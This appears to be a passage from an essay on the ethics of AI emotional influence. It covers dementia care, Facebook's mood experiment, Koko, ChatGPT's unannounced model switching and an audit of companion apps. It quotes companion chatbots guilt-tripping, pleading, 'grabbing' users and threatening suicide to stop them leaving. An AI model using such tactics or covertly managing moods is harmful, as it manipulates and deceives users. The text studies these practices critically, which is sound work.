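### Robot seals and a dead husband's voice

Care homes can also calm people with dementia without drugs. PARO, a furry robot seal, moves and makes noises when someone strokes or talks to it. Staff can play recordings of a resident's relatives, software can imitate a relative's voice, and a chatbot can keep a resident company for hours. All of these may involve false beliefs, but they differ in who creates the belief and how easily the resident can escape it.

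Irene is 86 and lives in a care home. Every afternoon she gets agitated and asks when her husband Frank, who died years ago, is coming. As with the refused heart tablets, staff should first find out what is wrong. She may be in pain, hungry or bored, or four o'clock may be when he used to get home.

Offering someone a robot seal needs little formality. A carer can put it on the table and say, "This is a toy seal. Would you like to hold it?" If Irene decides that it's alive, nobody has lied to her, and she can push it away, which she couldn't do with a drug hidden in her porridge. If she does, that should settle the matter for the afternoon, even if she lacks the capacity to explain why, because refusing comfort doesn't put her life at risk as refusing a heart drug might. The carer should also still talk to her, because a seal that keeps her quiet could easily become a reason to leave her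 alone.

When Irene asks about Frank, a carer could tell her that he is dead. If she can't remember it, she may hear the news as if for the first time every day. The carer could instead go along with her by saying, "You're thinking about Frank. What did he like for his tea?" That leaves her false belief in place without adding to it. Saying "He'll be here at six" would be an outright lie. Mr Justice Mostyn doubted that the two kinds of deception differ much morally, but they differ a lot in practice, because after the lie Irene may be standing at the door in her coat at six o'clock, and the carer will need another lie.

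A recording of Frank reading the football results is at least something he really said, although Irene may think he is in the next room. An AI imitation of Frank that rings her every afternoon is far more troubling. She will ask why he isn't home, and the software will have to keep making up reasons that no carer has approved. She may also do things for him that she wouldn't do for anyone else, so the home is using her marriage to manage her if "Frank" tells her to take her tablets or stay in her chair.

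The English safeguards for covert medication could be adapted to an AI that imitates Frank's voice. Irene's family, her carers and an independent advocate would meet to decide whether gentler methods had failed, and one of them would argue against using the voice. Each new function would need separate approval, as a new medicine would, so permission for ten minutes of reminiscence wouldn't cover reminders about tablets. Changing the underlying model would also require a new decision. For a fortnight, staff could use the voice on some afternoons and not others, and record how distressed Irene was, whether she ate and how she slept. They should stop using it if she was no calmer on the afternoons when she heard it. Even if she was calmer, someone would need to check that she wasn't spending her evenings looking for Frank.

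It would be better to ask Irene soon after her diagnosis, while she could still listen to a sample and say what she thought of it. Some people would be glad of the voice, and others would be appalled. Irene might agree to the football results but not the phone calls. This resembles Singh's directive, but it is easier to follow because staff can watch her face while she listens and switch the voice off if she looks upset.

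A chatbot with an identity of its own avoids much of this. It can tell Irene that it's a computer program, and tell her again the next day if she has forgotten. If she calls it by her sister's name, it doesn't have to correct her every time, but it shouldn't say that it remembers their holidays in Wales or promise to visit on Sunday.

### Why capable adults are different

An operator might argue that if carers may secretly calm Irene, its app may secretly calm the woman whose sister won't speak to her. The operator could add that the app's intervention is much milder than diazepam and works better if she doesn't notice it.

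But carers may hide a medicine only from someone who refuses it and can't understand what refusing means. The woman can understand, and the operator can ask her. While it can ask, secrecy is never the least restrictive option. Hiding the intervention gains very little if she would agree to it, and overrides a decision that is hers to make if she would refuse. The operator also can't appeal to her best interests, because she has the capacity to decide for herself.

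The operator might argue that she may lack capacity at one in the morning after a bottle of wine, and on some nights that could be true. But the chatbot can't assess her capacity any better than Joanne's assistant could, and no pharmacist, relative or advocate is there to object. If the chatbot suspects that she can't look after herself, it can offer help openly.

She may still agree not to hear about each adjustment, as she does when she turns on "steady". But that doesn't permit the app to lie to her. If she asks whether it is trying to calm her down, it has to tell her the truth, because she is able to make it stop.

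## Facebook's mood experiment and ChatGPT's unannounced model switching

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether their emotions would change. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending emotional ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen, and ChatGPT told users which model was answering only if they asked. Most of these people could have decided for themselves, so neither company had the reason a care home may have for hiding a drug from a resident who cannot. But OpenAI had announced its plan, which was meant to make conversations safer, whereas Facebook ran an experiment without announcing it.

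### What Facebook hid and what it measured

Facebook's news feed shows only a selection of what a user's friends post. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, designed an experiment that altered the selection. Their software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software left out posts of that kind with a probability between 10% and 90% that varied by user. The omitted posts stayed on the friends' own pages. For two control groups, the software left out posts at random.

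The same software then counted emotional words in what the users themselves wrote that week.

| Group | Positive words, compared with controls | Negative words, compared with controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw fewer positive posts | Down 0.10 percentage points | Up 0.04 |
| Saw fewer negative posts | Up 0.06 | Down 0.07 |

The largest of these changes was one positive word in a thousand. The users wrote about 122 million words in total, or fewer than 200 each, so the group that saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word for every five or six people. In standard deviations, the effect was at most 0.02, a tenth of the drop in loneliness after a session with the companion chatbot Jessie, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Kramer and colleagues had already argued that tiny effects add up across a network of Facebook's size. An average this small could also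 hide a larger effect on a few people, such as users who were already depressed, and the study didn't look for one.

Word counts are weak evidence of feeling. Software that looks for single words scores "I'm not happy" as positive and misses sarcasm. People also write for an audience. A woman whose feed is full of bad news may decide not to post about her holiday, and so use fewer positive words without feeling any worse. Nobody asked the users how they felt. The experiment shows that the feed slightly changed what people wrote, and the claim that it changed their emotions is an inference from that.

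Researchers can also study emotional contagion without altering what people see. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, recorded what a random sample of Twitter users saw and wrote during one week. They found that people tended to post positive tweets after seeing more positive material than expected, and negative tweets after seeing more negative material than expected. But friends may all be cheerful because their team has won, the kind of explanation an experiment rules out. Facebook therefore had a scientific reason to run an experiment, but not a reason to do it secretly.

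### Consent by data policy

The researchers wrote that their study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that users gave informed consent by accepting the policy before opening an account. That acceptance didn't meet the standard set out at the start, because hardly anyone reads such policies and this one gave no hint that Facebook might try to change a user's mood. The journalist Kashmir Hill found that the policy didn't mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

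The study also received little outside review. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, told The Atlantic that, according to the researchers' letter, Cornell University's ethics board had approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset" (quoted in Retraction Watch). Fiske presumed that the data already existed when the researchers applied to the board. If so, the board could consider what they did with the results but not what Facebook had done to its users. According to *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion* in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the two main complaints were that users had consented to nothing beyond the terms of service and that nobody independent had meaningfully reviewed the study.

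The paper came out in June 2014, and PNAS soon published an expression of concern by its editor-in-chief, Verma. Verma (2014) wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out, but defended the decision to publish. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people in the United States, did not bar the researchers from using the data.

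### Whether constant testing is a defence

Facebook's defenders said every large website does this. A month after the paper appeared, Christian Rudder, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, wrote that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time. OkCupid had told some badly matched couples they were well matched, to see whether they would get on. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *All the world's a laboratory?*, were more critical of Facebook but also pointed out that algorithms already filter what people see by largely opaque criteria.

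In a better version of this argument, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer points out that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even though they would accept either policy if it were imposed on everyone. If Facebook had shown all its users fewer gloomy posts, few would have noticed and probably nobody would have called it an experiment. Yet the change would have affected far more people, and Facebook would have learned less from it.

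Users hadn't agreed to the change in their feeds, tested or untested, so the experiment isn't justified by Meyer's correct point that testing a change doesn't make it worse. When a shop compares two colours for a button, any effect on mood is a side effect. Facebook changed the feed to find out whether people's emotions would follow, so it altered them deliberately, even if nobody at the company wished its users ill. Kramer later explained that the team wanted to know whether friends' happy posts made people feel left out, and was also concerned that friends' negativity might lead people to avoid visiting Facebook. The second reason is commercial, and users might have wanted to know about it.

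Facebook could easily have asked for consent. It had about 845 million monthly users then, so the study needed fewer than one in a thousand of them. It could have invited people to join a study of the news feed, told them that it would withhold some details until the end, and assigned the volunteers at random. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the results might have applied less well to everyone else, but the comparison between groups would still have been sound. Facebook could also have told the 689,003 people afterwards. Instead, they learned from the press that such an experiment had taken place, and Discover's *Facebook experiments on users faces blowback* reports that the news angered scores of users and privacy advocates.

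### Koko's co-written messages

Koko is a nonprofit peer-support service, where people describe a problem anonymously and other users reply. On 6 January 2023 its co-founder Robert Morris announced on Twitter that it had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. The model drafted replies under human supervision. Morris reported that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, and that response times halved. Koko still withdrew the feature quickly, because "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work".

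Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris then wrote that Koko had not paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge, that the feature was opt-in, and that everyone knew about it during the few days it was live. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because if everyone knew from the start, it isn't clear who learned about the machine later. Morris may have meant that the helpers opted in, but a helper who accepts a draft can't consent for the person who reads it. "It didn't work" is better read as an impression than a result, since Morris published no figures on how recipients reacted.

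Still, he plausibly attributed the failure to simulated empathy feeling empty because a machine hasn't lived through anything. Someone who writes to a peer-support service wants good advice, but also wants another person to have spent five minutes thinking about them. If software wrote the reply, they received less of another person's attention than they believed. Facebook users don't lose anything comparable when they learn how the feed chose a post.

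### Messages that went to another model

OpenAI announced its plan to switch models before carrying it out. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), dated 2 September, said that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detected "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models, which take longer to work through a problem before answering, had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

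Later that month, users noticed that replies sometimes came from a model they hadn't picked. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, traced some of these replies to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The Decoder, reporting on this analysis, wrote that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness.

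Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI had started testing a system that might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that the system switched models one message at a time, that the change was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. "Sensitive and emotional topics" covers more than "acute distress". For example, a man who writes that he misses his dog has raised an emotional topic, but he isn't in acute distress. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it wasn't entirely clear how sensitive a topic had to be.

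Paying customers were furious. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Users couldn't turn the switching off, and Nield compared their complaint to having to watch television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children. Many of the complaints were still about the switching when OpenAI staff took questions on Reddit that November. According to The Decoder, users said they had triggered it by venting about work or describing violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some said they were neurodivergent or under stress and relied on ChatGPT to behave consistently. These were keen users with a grievance, so their complaints don't show how most users felt, and most may never have noticed the switching.

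ChatGPT did begin to show a notice. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, Diana (2025) complained on OpenAI's forum that an older model had become emotionally flat. Another user replied with a quote from OpenAI's help page, which described a note under some replies that read "Used GPT-5", with an explanation that some sensitive conversations go to models that handle them with extra care. A third user objected that the phone app didn't show the note, and that on a computer you had to hover over a tiny icon to see it.

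According to the same help page, a model's own statement about which model it is "can be mistaken or generic", and users should trust the note instead. So before the note appeared, a user who followed Turley's suggestion and asked ChatGPT might have got a wrong answer.

### Was OpenAI managing moods?

OpenAI's main purpose seems to have been different from Facebook's. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, concentrates on replies that affirm delusions, mishandle talk of suicide or encourage people to rely on the chatbot at the expense of their lives outside it. A model can avoid telling someone how to hurt themselves without changing how they feel. By the test used at the start, this part of the work changes how ChatGPT handles distress, and any effect on the user's mood is secondary.

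However, some of the replies aim to change the user's feelings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 update that helps ChatGPT "de-escalate conversations" in language that feels "supportive and grounding". OpenAI also published a sample reply to a frightened user who thinks aircraft are stealing his thoughts. It gives him a grounding exercise to "calm the panic", which begins with naming five things he can see. The reply succeeds only if it makes him less frightened, which he badly needs. Switching models is therefore mostly a safety measure, but it can lead to a reply that deliberately changes the user's mood.

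The effect on people who were only venting is harder to describe. Some had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with a warm manner, because talking to it made them feel better. If a message about a bad day went to a less warm model, they lost some of that comfort. OpenAI probably didn't intend to make them feel worse, but it could have foreseen the effect. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* now acknowledges that losing a familiar style can be disappointing, especially for someone it had helped through stressful moments.

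The new model's replies seem to have been safer. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses. However, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and they judged the replies without asking users how they felt afterward. The comparison is also weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary sadness, such as that of the man who misses his dog.

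He was likely to be flagged anyway because, as with mood detectors, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases when the thing being detected is rare. OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 20 ordinary messages for every one that contained such signs. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people in danger, which is reasonable when the consequence is a slightly stiffer reply. But most of the people such a system affects may not be in danger, so OpenAI can't use the few who are to justify not telling users about the switch.

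### How ChatGPT handles distress now

OpenAI changed the arrangement within weeks. From 3 October 2025, it redirected sensitive messages from its non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it had retrained to handle them. In February 2026, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so users can no longer choose the model that many of them had complained about losing.

It isn't clear whether ChatGPT still switches models when a conversation turns emotional. A late October 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains how to choose a model and what happens when a user reaches a limit, but it doesn't mention emotional topics. OpenAI's November index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, doesn't list the page about the "Used GPT-5" note. OpenAI may have ended the practice or just stopped describing it.

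OpenAI's more recent announcements are about training and memory. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier chats. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. This may well protect people better than switching models mid-chat, though it also makes the influence harder to notice. A user could spot a change of model by its manner or label, but a reply that is more careful because of something she wrote last week looks like any other. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether users can read these notes or find out when ChatGPT has used one.

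OpenAI has been more open in handling other risks. When its systems run extra checks on a request about biology or computer security, the user sees a message and can choose to retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promises that it "will not silently switch models through this control". So the company already has a way to notify users at the moment of a switch.

### Four things a person can know

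People who say "They didn't tell us" may mean that they weren't told that an influence was occurring, when it occurred, how it worked or what it was for. By comparison, Sarah, the first patient with a personalised closed-loop implant for depression, knew three of these four things.

| | Facebook, 2012 | ChatGPT, late September 2025 | Sarah's implant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| That it occurs | No | Yes, for anyone who had read the announcement | Yes, before surgery |
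| When | No | Only by asking, and the answer could be wrong | No, she couldn't feel the pulses |
| Method | No | Partly: another model, but not exactly what set off the switch | Yes |
| Purpose | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes |

Like Sarah, or the woman who turns on "steady" in her companion app, people can agree to go without a notice of each change, as long as they know that the influence occurs and what it is for. Facebook's users knew neither, which was a bigger problem than the missing notices.

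The timing of disclosure mattered more for ChatGPT than for Sarah because ChatGPT users had picked a model by name and would assume that an unlabeled reply came from it. A doctor who refuses to prescribe the drug a patient wants still may not put a different drug in the same box. Likewise, OpenAI had no duty to keep supplying GPT-4o to distressed users or anyone else, but it should have told users at the time that a different model was replying.

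Users need less detail about the method than about the purpose. If OpenAI published the exact phrases that trigger a switch, people planning to hurt themselves could avoid them. It would be enough to name the kinds of topic involved and give a few examples, including mild ones. The stated purpose should be specific, because "more helpful and beneficial responses" could describe the aim of almost any change to a chatbot. A user who read "We do this to avoid encouraging self-harm, and to calm people who are panicking" would know what she was agreeing to, or what she might object to.

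Disclosure isn't consent, even when it is complete. A user who knew all four things in September 2025 still couldn't switch the system off.

### Whether a notice spoils the help

There are serious reasons to tell users less. Someone who has just admitted to a frightening thought may read "we detected distress" as a diagnosis, or as a sign that a stranger is watching. She may feel ashamed and close the app. A notice might also make the help less effective by revealing how it works.

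The evidence on the second worry is mostly reassuring, though none of it comes from people in crisis. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive for the end of life, with either comfort or a longer life already ticked. People tended to keep whichever choice was ticked, even when the researchers had explained what they were doing. In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns and colleagues (2018) suggested an amount for students to give towards climate protection. Telling students that the suggestion might influence them, what its purpose was, or both did not significantly reduce its effect.

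*Placebos without deception reduce self-report and neural measures of emotional distress* (2020) supports the same conclusion. Guevarra and colleagues gave people a nasal spray, told them it was only salt water, and explained how placebos can help anyway. These people found unpleasant pictures less distressing than others who believed the same spray was meant to improve the recordings. The explanation was part of what worked, so a chatbot might even help a user more by telling her why it suggests naming five things in the room.

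The exception is help whose value depends on who gives it. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin et al., 2024) found that people felt more heard after replies written by AI, but less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Morris reported something similar at Koko. Honesty can make such help less effective, but Koko's users were still entitled to know, because they had come partly to hear from a person. ChatGPT's users already know that they are talking to a machine, so learning that a different model has answered should reduce the benefit much less. Someone deeply attached to GPT-4o might mind a good deal, but she is also the person most likely to notice an unannounced change and feel deceived.

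Careful wording can partly address the worry about shame. OpenAI can tell users that the model has changed without telling them how the software classified them. If the woman whose sister won't speak to her triggers a switch at one in the morning, the reply should come first, with a line in small type beneath it that says "A different model answered this message." Tapping the line would open an explanation that switches happen with personal subjects, that a switch doesn't mean anyone thinks she is ill, and why OpenAI makes them. She can read it then or the next day.

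OpenAI's own practice also counts against secrecy in the gravest cases. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* pictures the "Help is available" message, with a crisis number, that ChatGPT shows people who may be in danger. Trusted Contact lets an adult nominate someone for OpenAI to alert if they seem likely to hurt themselves. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, ChatGPT warns the user that this may happen before OpenAI alerts the contact. If OpenAI can send that warning to someone who may be suicidal, it can also send a man who misses his dog the far less revealing notice that another model wrote the reply.

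Nobody seems to have published a test of such notices on people in real distress, so the notices may drive away more users than these studies suggest. OpenAI could find out by showing users different versions and recording how many stop writing or go on to contact a helpline. Because that would be an experiment on distressed people, users should be able to join or refuse beforehand, when they are calmer, and someone outside the company should review the plan before it starts.

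## Companion apps that answer goodbyes with guilt

OpenAI switched models mainly to keep its users safe. When a companion app sends a pleading message to a user who is trying to leave, the company gains more than the user does. The user can also read the whole message, so a notice like the one OpenAI should have given would add little. If such messages are wrong, secrecy can't be the only reason.

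The main evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp. They first looked at whether people say goodbye to chatbots or simply close the app. In three collections of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations included a farewell, and the share could rise above half in long ones. The operator can tell from a farewell exactly when a user wants to stop, and a company that earns money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" that moment, as De Freitas puts it in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

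### What the apps replied

The researchers then said goodbye 1,200 times, 200 on each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, the wellbeing app from the student trial described earlier. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each casual chat, so no real users took part. After four exchanges the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. Two of them sorted the replies by hand and counted only those they agreed on.

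PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5%, Chai 13.5% and Flourish 0%. The headline rate of 37.4% is the average without Flourish. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. An earlier version of the paper put the rate at 43%, and the abstract of a later version still gave that figure. That abstract also calls the farewells "real", which is misleading given who wrote the conversations.

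The manipulative replies fell into six kinds. The last two columns of the table come from experiments in which people received or read such replies.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after the reply | Wish to stop using the app (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
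| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nobody had said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Plain goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" (a more neutral version for the last column) | – | 16 seconds | 46 |

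The most common tactic, which treats the user's exit as premature, is also the mildest. Hosts often say "Going already?" to their guests, and nobody thinks worse of them. But even excluding this tactic, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps used another one.

A harder problem is that the audit used popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, apps that people use partly for role play. Someone who has chosen to talk to a jealous vampire may enjoy it when he grabs their arm. The audit can't distinguish such a line from an attempt to keep an ordinary user online. It also covers only the first few minutes with a new user, so we don't know whether the apps' replies become more or less clingy over time.

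*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes Flourish's clean record as a sign that manipulation is a design choice. That record does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish differs from the other five apps in several ways. Its makers designed it around wellness and mental health, it operates as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), and it sold no premium extras at the time. We can't infer that managers of the other apps asked for replies that make users feel guilty. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether those replies came from the developers' instructions, from training the models to hold attention, or from something nobody planned.

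### Why people stayed

The researchers ran three experiments with 3,458 American adults in total (the abstract says 3,300). In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, and the researchers then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a kind goodbye or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

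All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. The reported "up to 14×" rise in engagement refers to the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 messages after the kind goodbye and 3.60 after the teaser about one more thing. The multiple is so large because most people sent nothing after a kind goodbye. In absolute terms, the teaser added a few short messages and less than a minute and a half.

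Two features of the design probably made the effect look bigger. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to keep talking. The kind goodbye, which wished them "a calm and peaceful day", also closed the conversation, while each manipulative reply gave them something to answer. A harmless question such as "Any plans for the evening?" would have been a useful comparison, because it might also have kept people for a while.

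Afterwards, people rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed, but curiosity explained the effect of the teaser. Anger explained why people wrote more after the other tactics, though not why they spent longer, which suggests that they wrote a quick complaint and left. One person whose arm Jessie had grabbed asked, "Are you threatening me?"

Guilt did not explain why people kept chatting, even after "I need you!" The researchers had expected this, because people rarely feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago. But when they read 250 of the conversations that continued, they found that many people had stayed a little longer out of politeness. After the plea, 54% of those who wrote back did so politely. One reassured Jessie that "You have been more than enough." Across all the tactics, three quarters of those who carried on repeated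 that they were leaving.

In the next experiment, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People who got it were more curious than those who got a plain goodbye (about 68 versus 51 out of 100), but no more eager to continue for fun.

The last experiment measured the backlash by asking 1,137 participants to read a short exchange on a fictional app and say whether they would stop using it, warn others about it, or hold the company legally responsible. The plea and the grabbed arm did badly on every measure. The teaser did no worse than a plain goodbye on any of them, and "You're leaving already?" did worse only on legal responsibility. The researchers attribute this to the tone of the last two messages, which are friendly and don't give orders.

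In an interview with Karpas (2026), published in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas has since said that people are "not very good at detecting" the teaser as manipulation. That is a little too strong, because participants in the last experiment rated all five tactics, including the teaser, as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. They noticed the manipulation when asked about it in a questionnaire, though they didn't much mind it, and they may well notice it less in a live chat, where nobody asks. According to a 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity is less effective at keeping people when they perceive manipulative intent.

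### Goodbyes after months together

Guilt may matter more once the user has a relationship with the companion. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it when life got better. He immediately asked what was wrong. Another woman, who had finished her exams and wanted to delete the app, said the farewell made her "second-guess everything".

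The worst case involved a woman who tried to break up with a character who had begun telling her what to wear. The character replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her, and she has been scared to try another AI relationship.

Accounts from sixteen volunteers, some of whom the researchers found through their public posts, can't show how common any of this is. They do suggest that the experiments, whose participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, underestimate what pleading can do. Blame is harder to assign for the character who threatened suicide, because another user had created him, basing him on a mentally ill character in a book, and quite possibly nobody at the company imagined he would make such a threat. But the company decides whether its characters may respond to a break-up that way, and it can change that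 decision once it knows.

Replika told Wired that its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages breaks, according to the article excerpted in Briefly's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*. Character.AI said it hadn't reviewed the study, and Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz didn't respond. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on newer models, so the rates for individual apps may be out of date.

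General assistants have this problem too. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*, researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, looked at assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as Replika and Character.AI. They listed 37 dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interests.

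### The operator's conflict of interest

For most of a conversation, the user and the operator both want her to enjoy it. When she says goodbye, she wants to leave, but the operator may earn more from advertisements, subscriptions or purchases if she stays.

Competition will probably push companies to drop messages that plead or threaten, because people say they would abandon an app that sends them. But companies have a commercial reason to keep the teaser, which held people longest and did not hurt the fictional company's reputation. De Freitas, who teaches marketing, advised companies to reconsider these tactics or at least to consider "only using some of them", according to Harvard Gazette. That is sound business advice, but competition will tend to leave users with the messages they don't notice, which De Freitas told Karpas may be the most pernicious.

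An operator that tests several ways of saying goodbye and keeps whichever leads to the longest sessions will end up with something like the teaser, even if everyone on the team is kind and nobody has thought about manipulation.

An operator could disclose this conflict of interest, as doctors must, but that may not help users much at the moment of leaving. Michal Luria, one of the researchers behind the list of dark patterns, told Karpas that nearly all users know they're talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond. Someone who knows that the company profits from her staying may still find it rude to leave a question unanswered. Removing the incentive from farewells would be more effective. An operator could exclude them from any test that rewards longer sessions, and judge them by whether users who said they were leaving actually left.

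### Three accounts of manipulation

So far, a reply has counted as manipulative if the two researchers who sorted the replies agreed that it was. Philosophers disagree about what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ways a man called Irving might get a woman called Tonya to do what he wants. He could lay a guilt trip on her, nag her, make her doubt her own judgment, or let her know that he'll sulk if she refuses. Companion apps have used versions of several of these tactics. An account of manipulation should explain what the tactics have in common, and why Irving does nothing wrong if he just tells Tonya the facts.

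Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think the common element is hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in their decision-making. Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A teenager targeted this way can't tell why she is seeing the advertisement at that moment.

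This describes the teaser quite well, since the user sees the words "one more thing" but may not realise that they are there to keep her. It fits the plea badly. "Please don't leave, I need you!" openly states what the character wants, and the people who compared Jessie's farewell to a possessive ex had recognised the tactic at once. The company's interest behind the character's feelings is still hidden, but the plea would remain a guilt trip even if the app added, "and the company would like you to stay too". Guilt trips between humans often work on people who know exactly what is happening.

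The philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation doesn't depend on secrecy. He holds that our beliefs, desires and emotions can be better or worse responses to how things are, and that a manipulator tries to push them away from what the manipulator himself thinks they should be. For example, Irving manipulates Tonya if he makes her feel guilty when he knows she has done nothing wrong. If she has let him down and he tells her so, her guilt is deserved and he hasn't manipulated her.

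On this view the plea is manipulative because it invites guilt where there is no victim. Nobody has good reason to think that Jessie suffers when a user goes to bed. The teaser invites curiosity, which is reasonable if someone has something to tell you, but a chatbot usually has no news waiting. The model writes the "one more thing" only after the user asks what it is, so she is curious about something that doesn't exist yet.

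Noggle's account is harder to apply to the grabbed arm. Few users believe that anything is holding them, and their irritation is an accurate response to a chatbot that keeps pressing them to stay. The account also requires that somebody intend to put the user in a faulty state of mind, and perhaps nobody did if the operator only compared session lengths.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, argues that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method because it works, without caring whether it helps that person see what reasons she has. The carelessness needn't be hidden, and the manipulator needn't intend to cause a false belief. An operator that keeps a farewell message because it lengthens sessions is careless in this sense.

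| Reply to a goodbye | Hidden influence | Faulty belief, desire or emotion | Careless influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "One more thing" | Yes, if she doesn't see what it's for | Yes, if there was nothing to tell | Yes |
| "I need you!" | No | Yes, guilt with no victim | Yes |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | No | Probably, because she doesn't owe one | Yes |
| A grabbed arm | No | Doubtful | Yes |
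| "You're leaving already?" | Usually not | Slightly, if it suggests that she has disappointed someone | Only if the operator keeps it because it works |
| "Good night, sleep well" | No | No | No, unless it is only there to bring her back |

Klenk's account covers the most cases here, and it places the fault in how the operator chooses its messages, which seems right. But it may cover too much. A nurse who speaks softly to calm a frightened patient isn't giving him reasons by doing so, and neither is a chatbot that asks a panicking user to name five things in the room. If both are manipulating people, we can no longer use the word to identify what to avoid.

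The best answer is that the nurse does care about the patient's reasons for being afraid, even though she soothes him without addressing them. If the building were on fire, she would stop soothing him and get him out. Her method bypasses his reasoning, but her decision to use it depends on whether he has anything to fear. We can ask whether a chatbot's decision to calm people also depends on whether they have good reason to be upset, and the question is most awkward when they do.

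### Angry about an unfair dismissal

Nadia ran the stockroom of a furniture shop. On Friday her manager fired her over missing sofas, although she had shown him records a week earlier proving that a delivery firm had lost them. At eleven that night she told her companion app what had happened and said she could scream. The app usually tries to reduce distress, so it suggested a breathing exercise and said her manager was probably under a lot of pressure.

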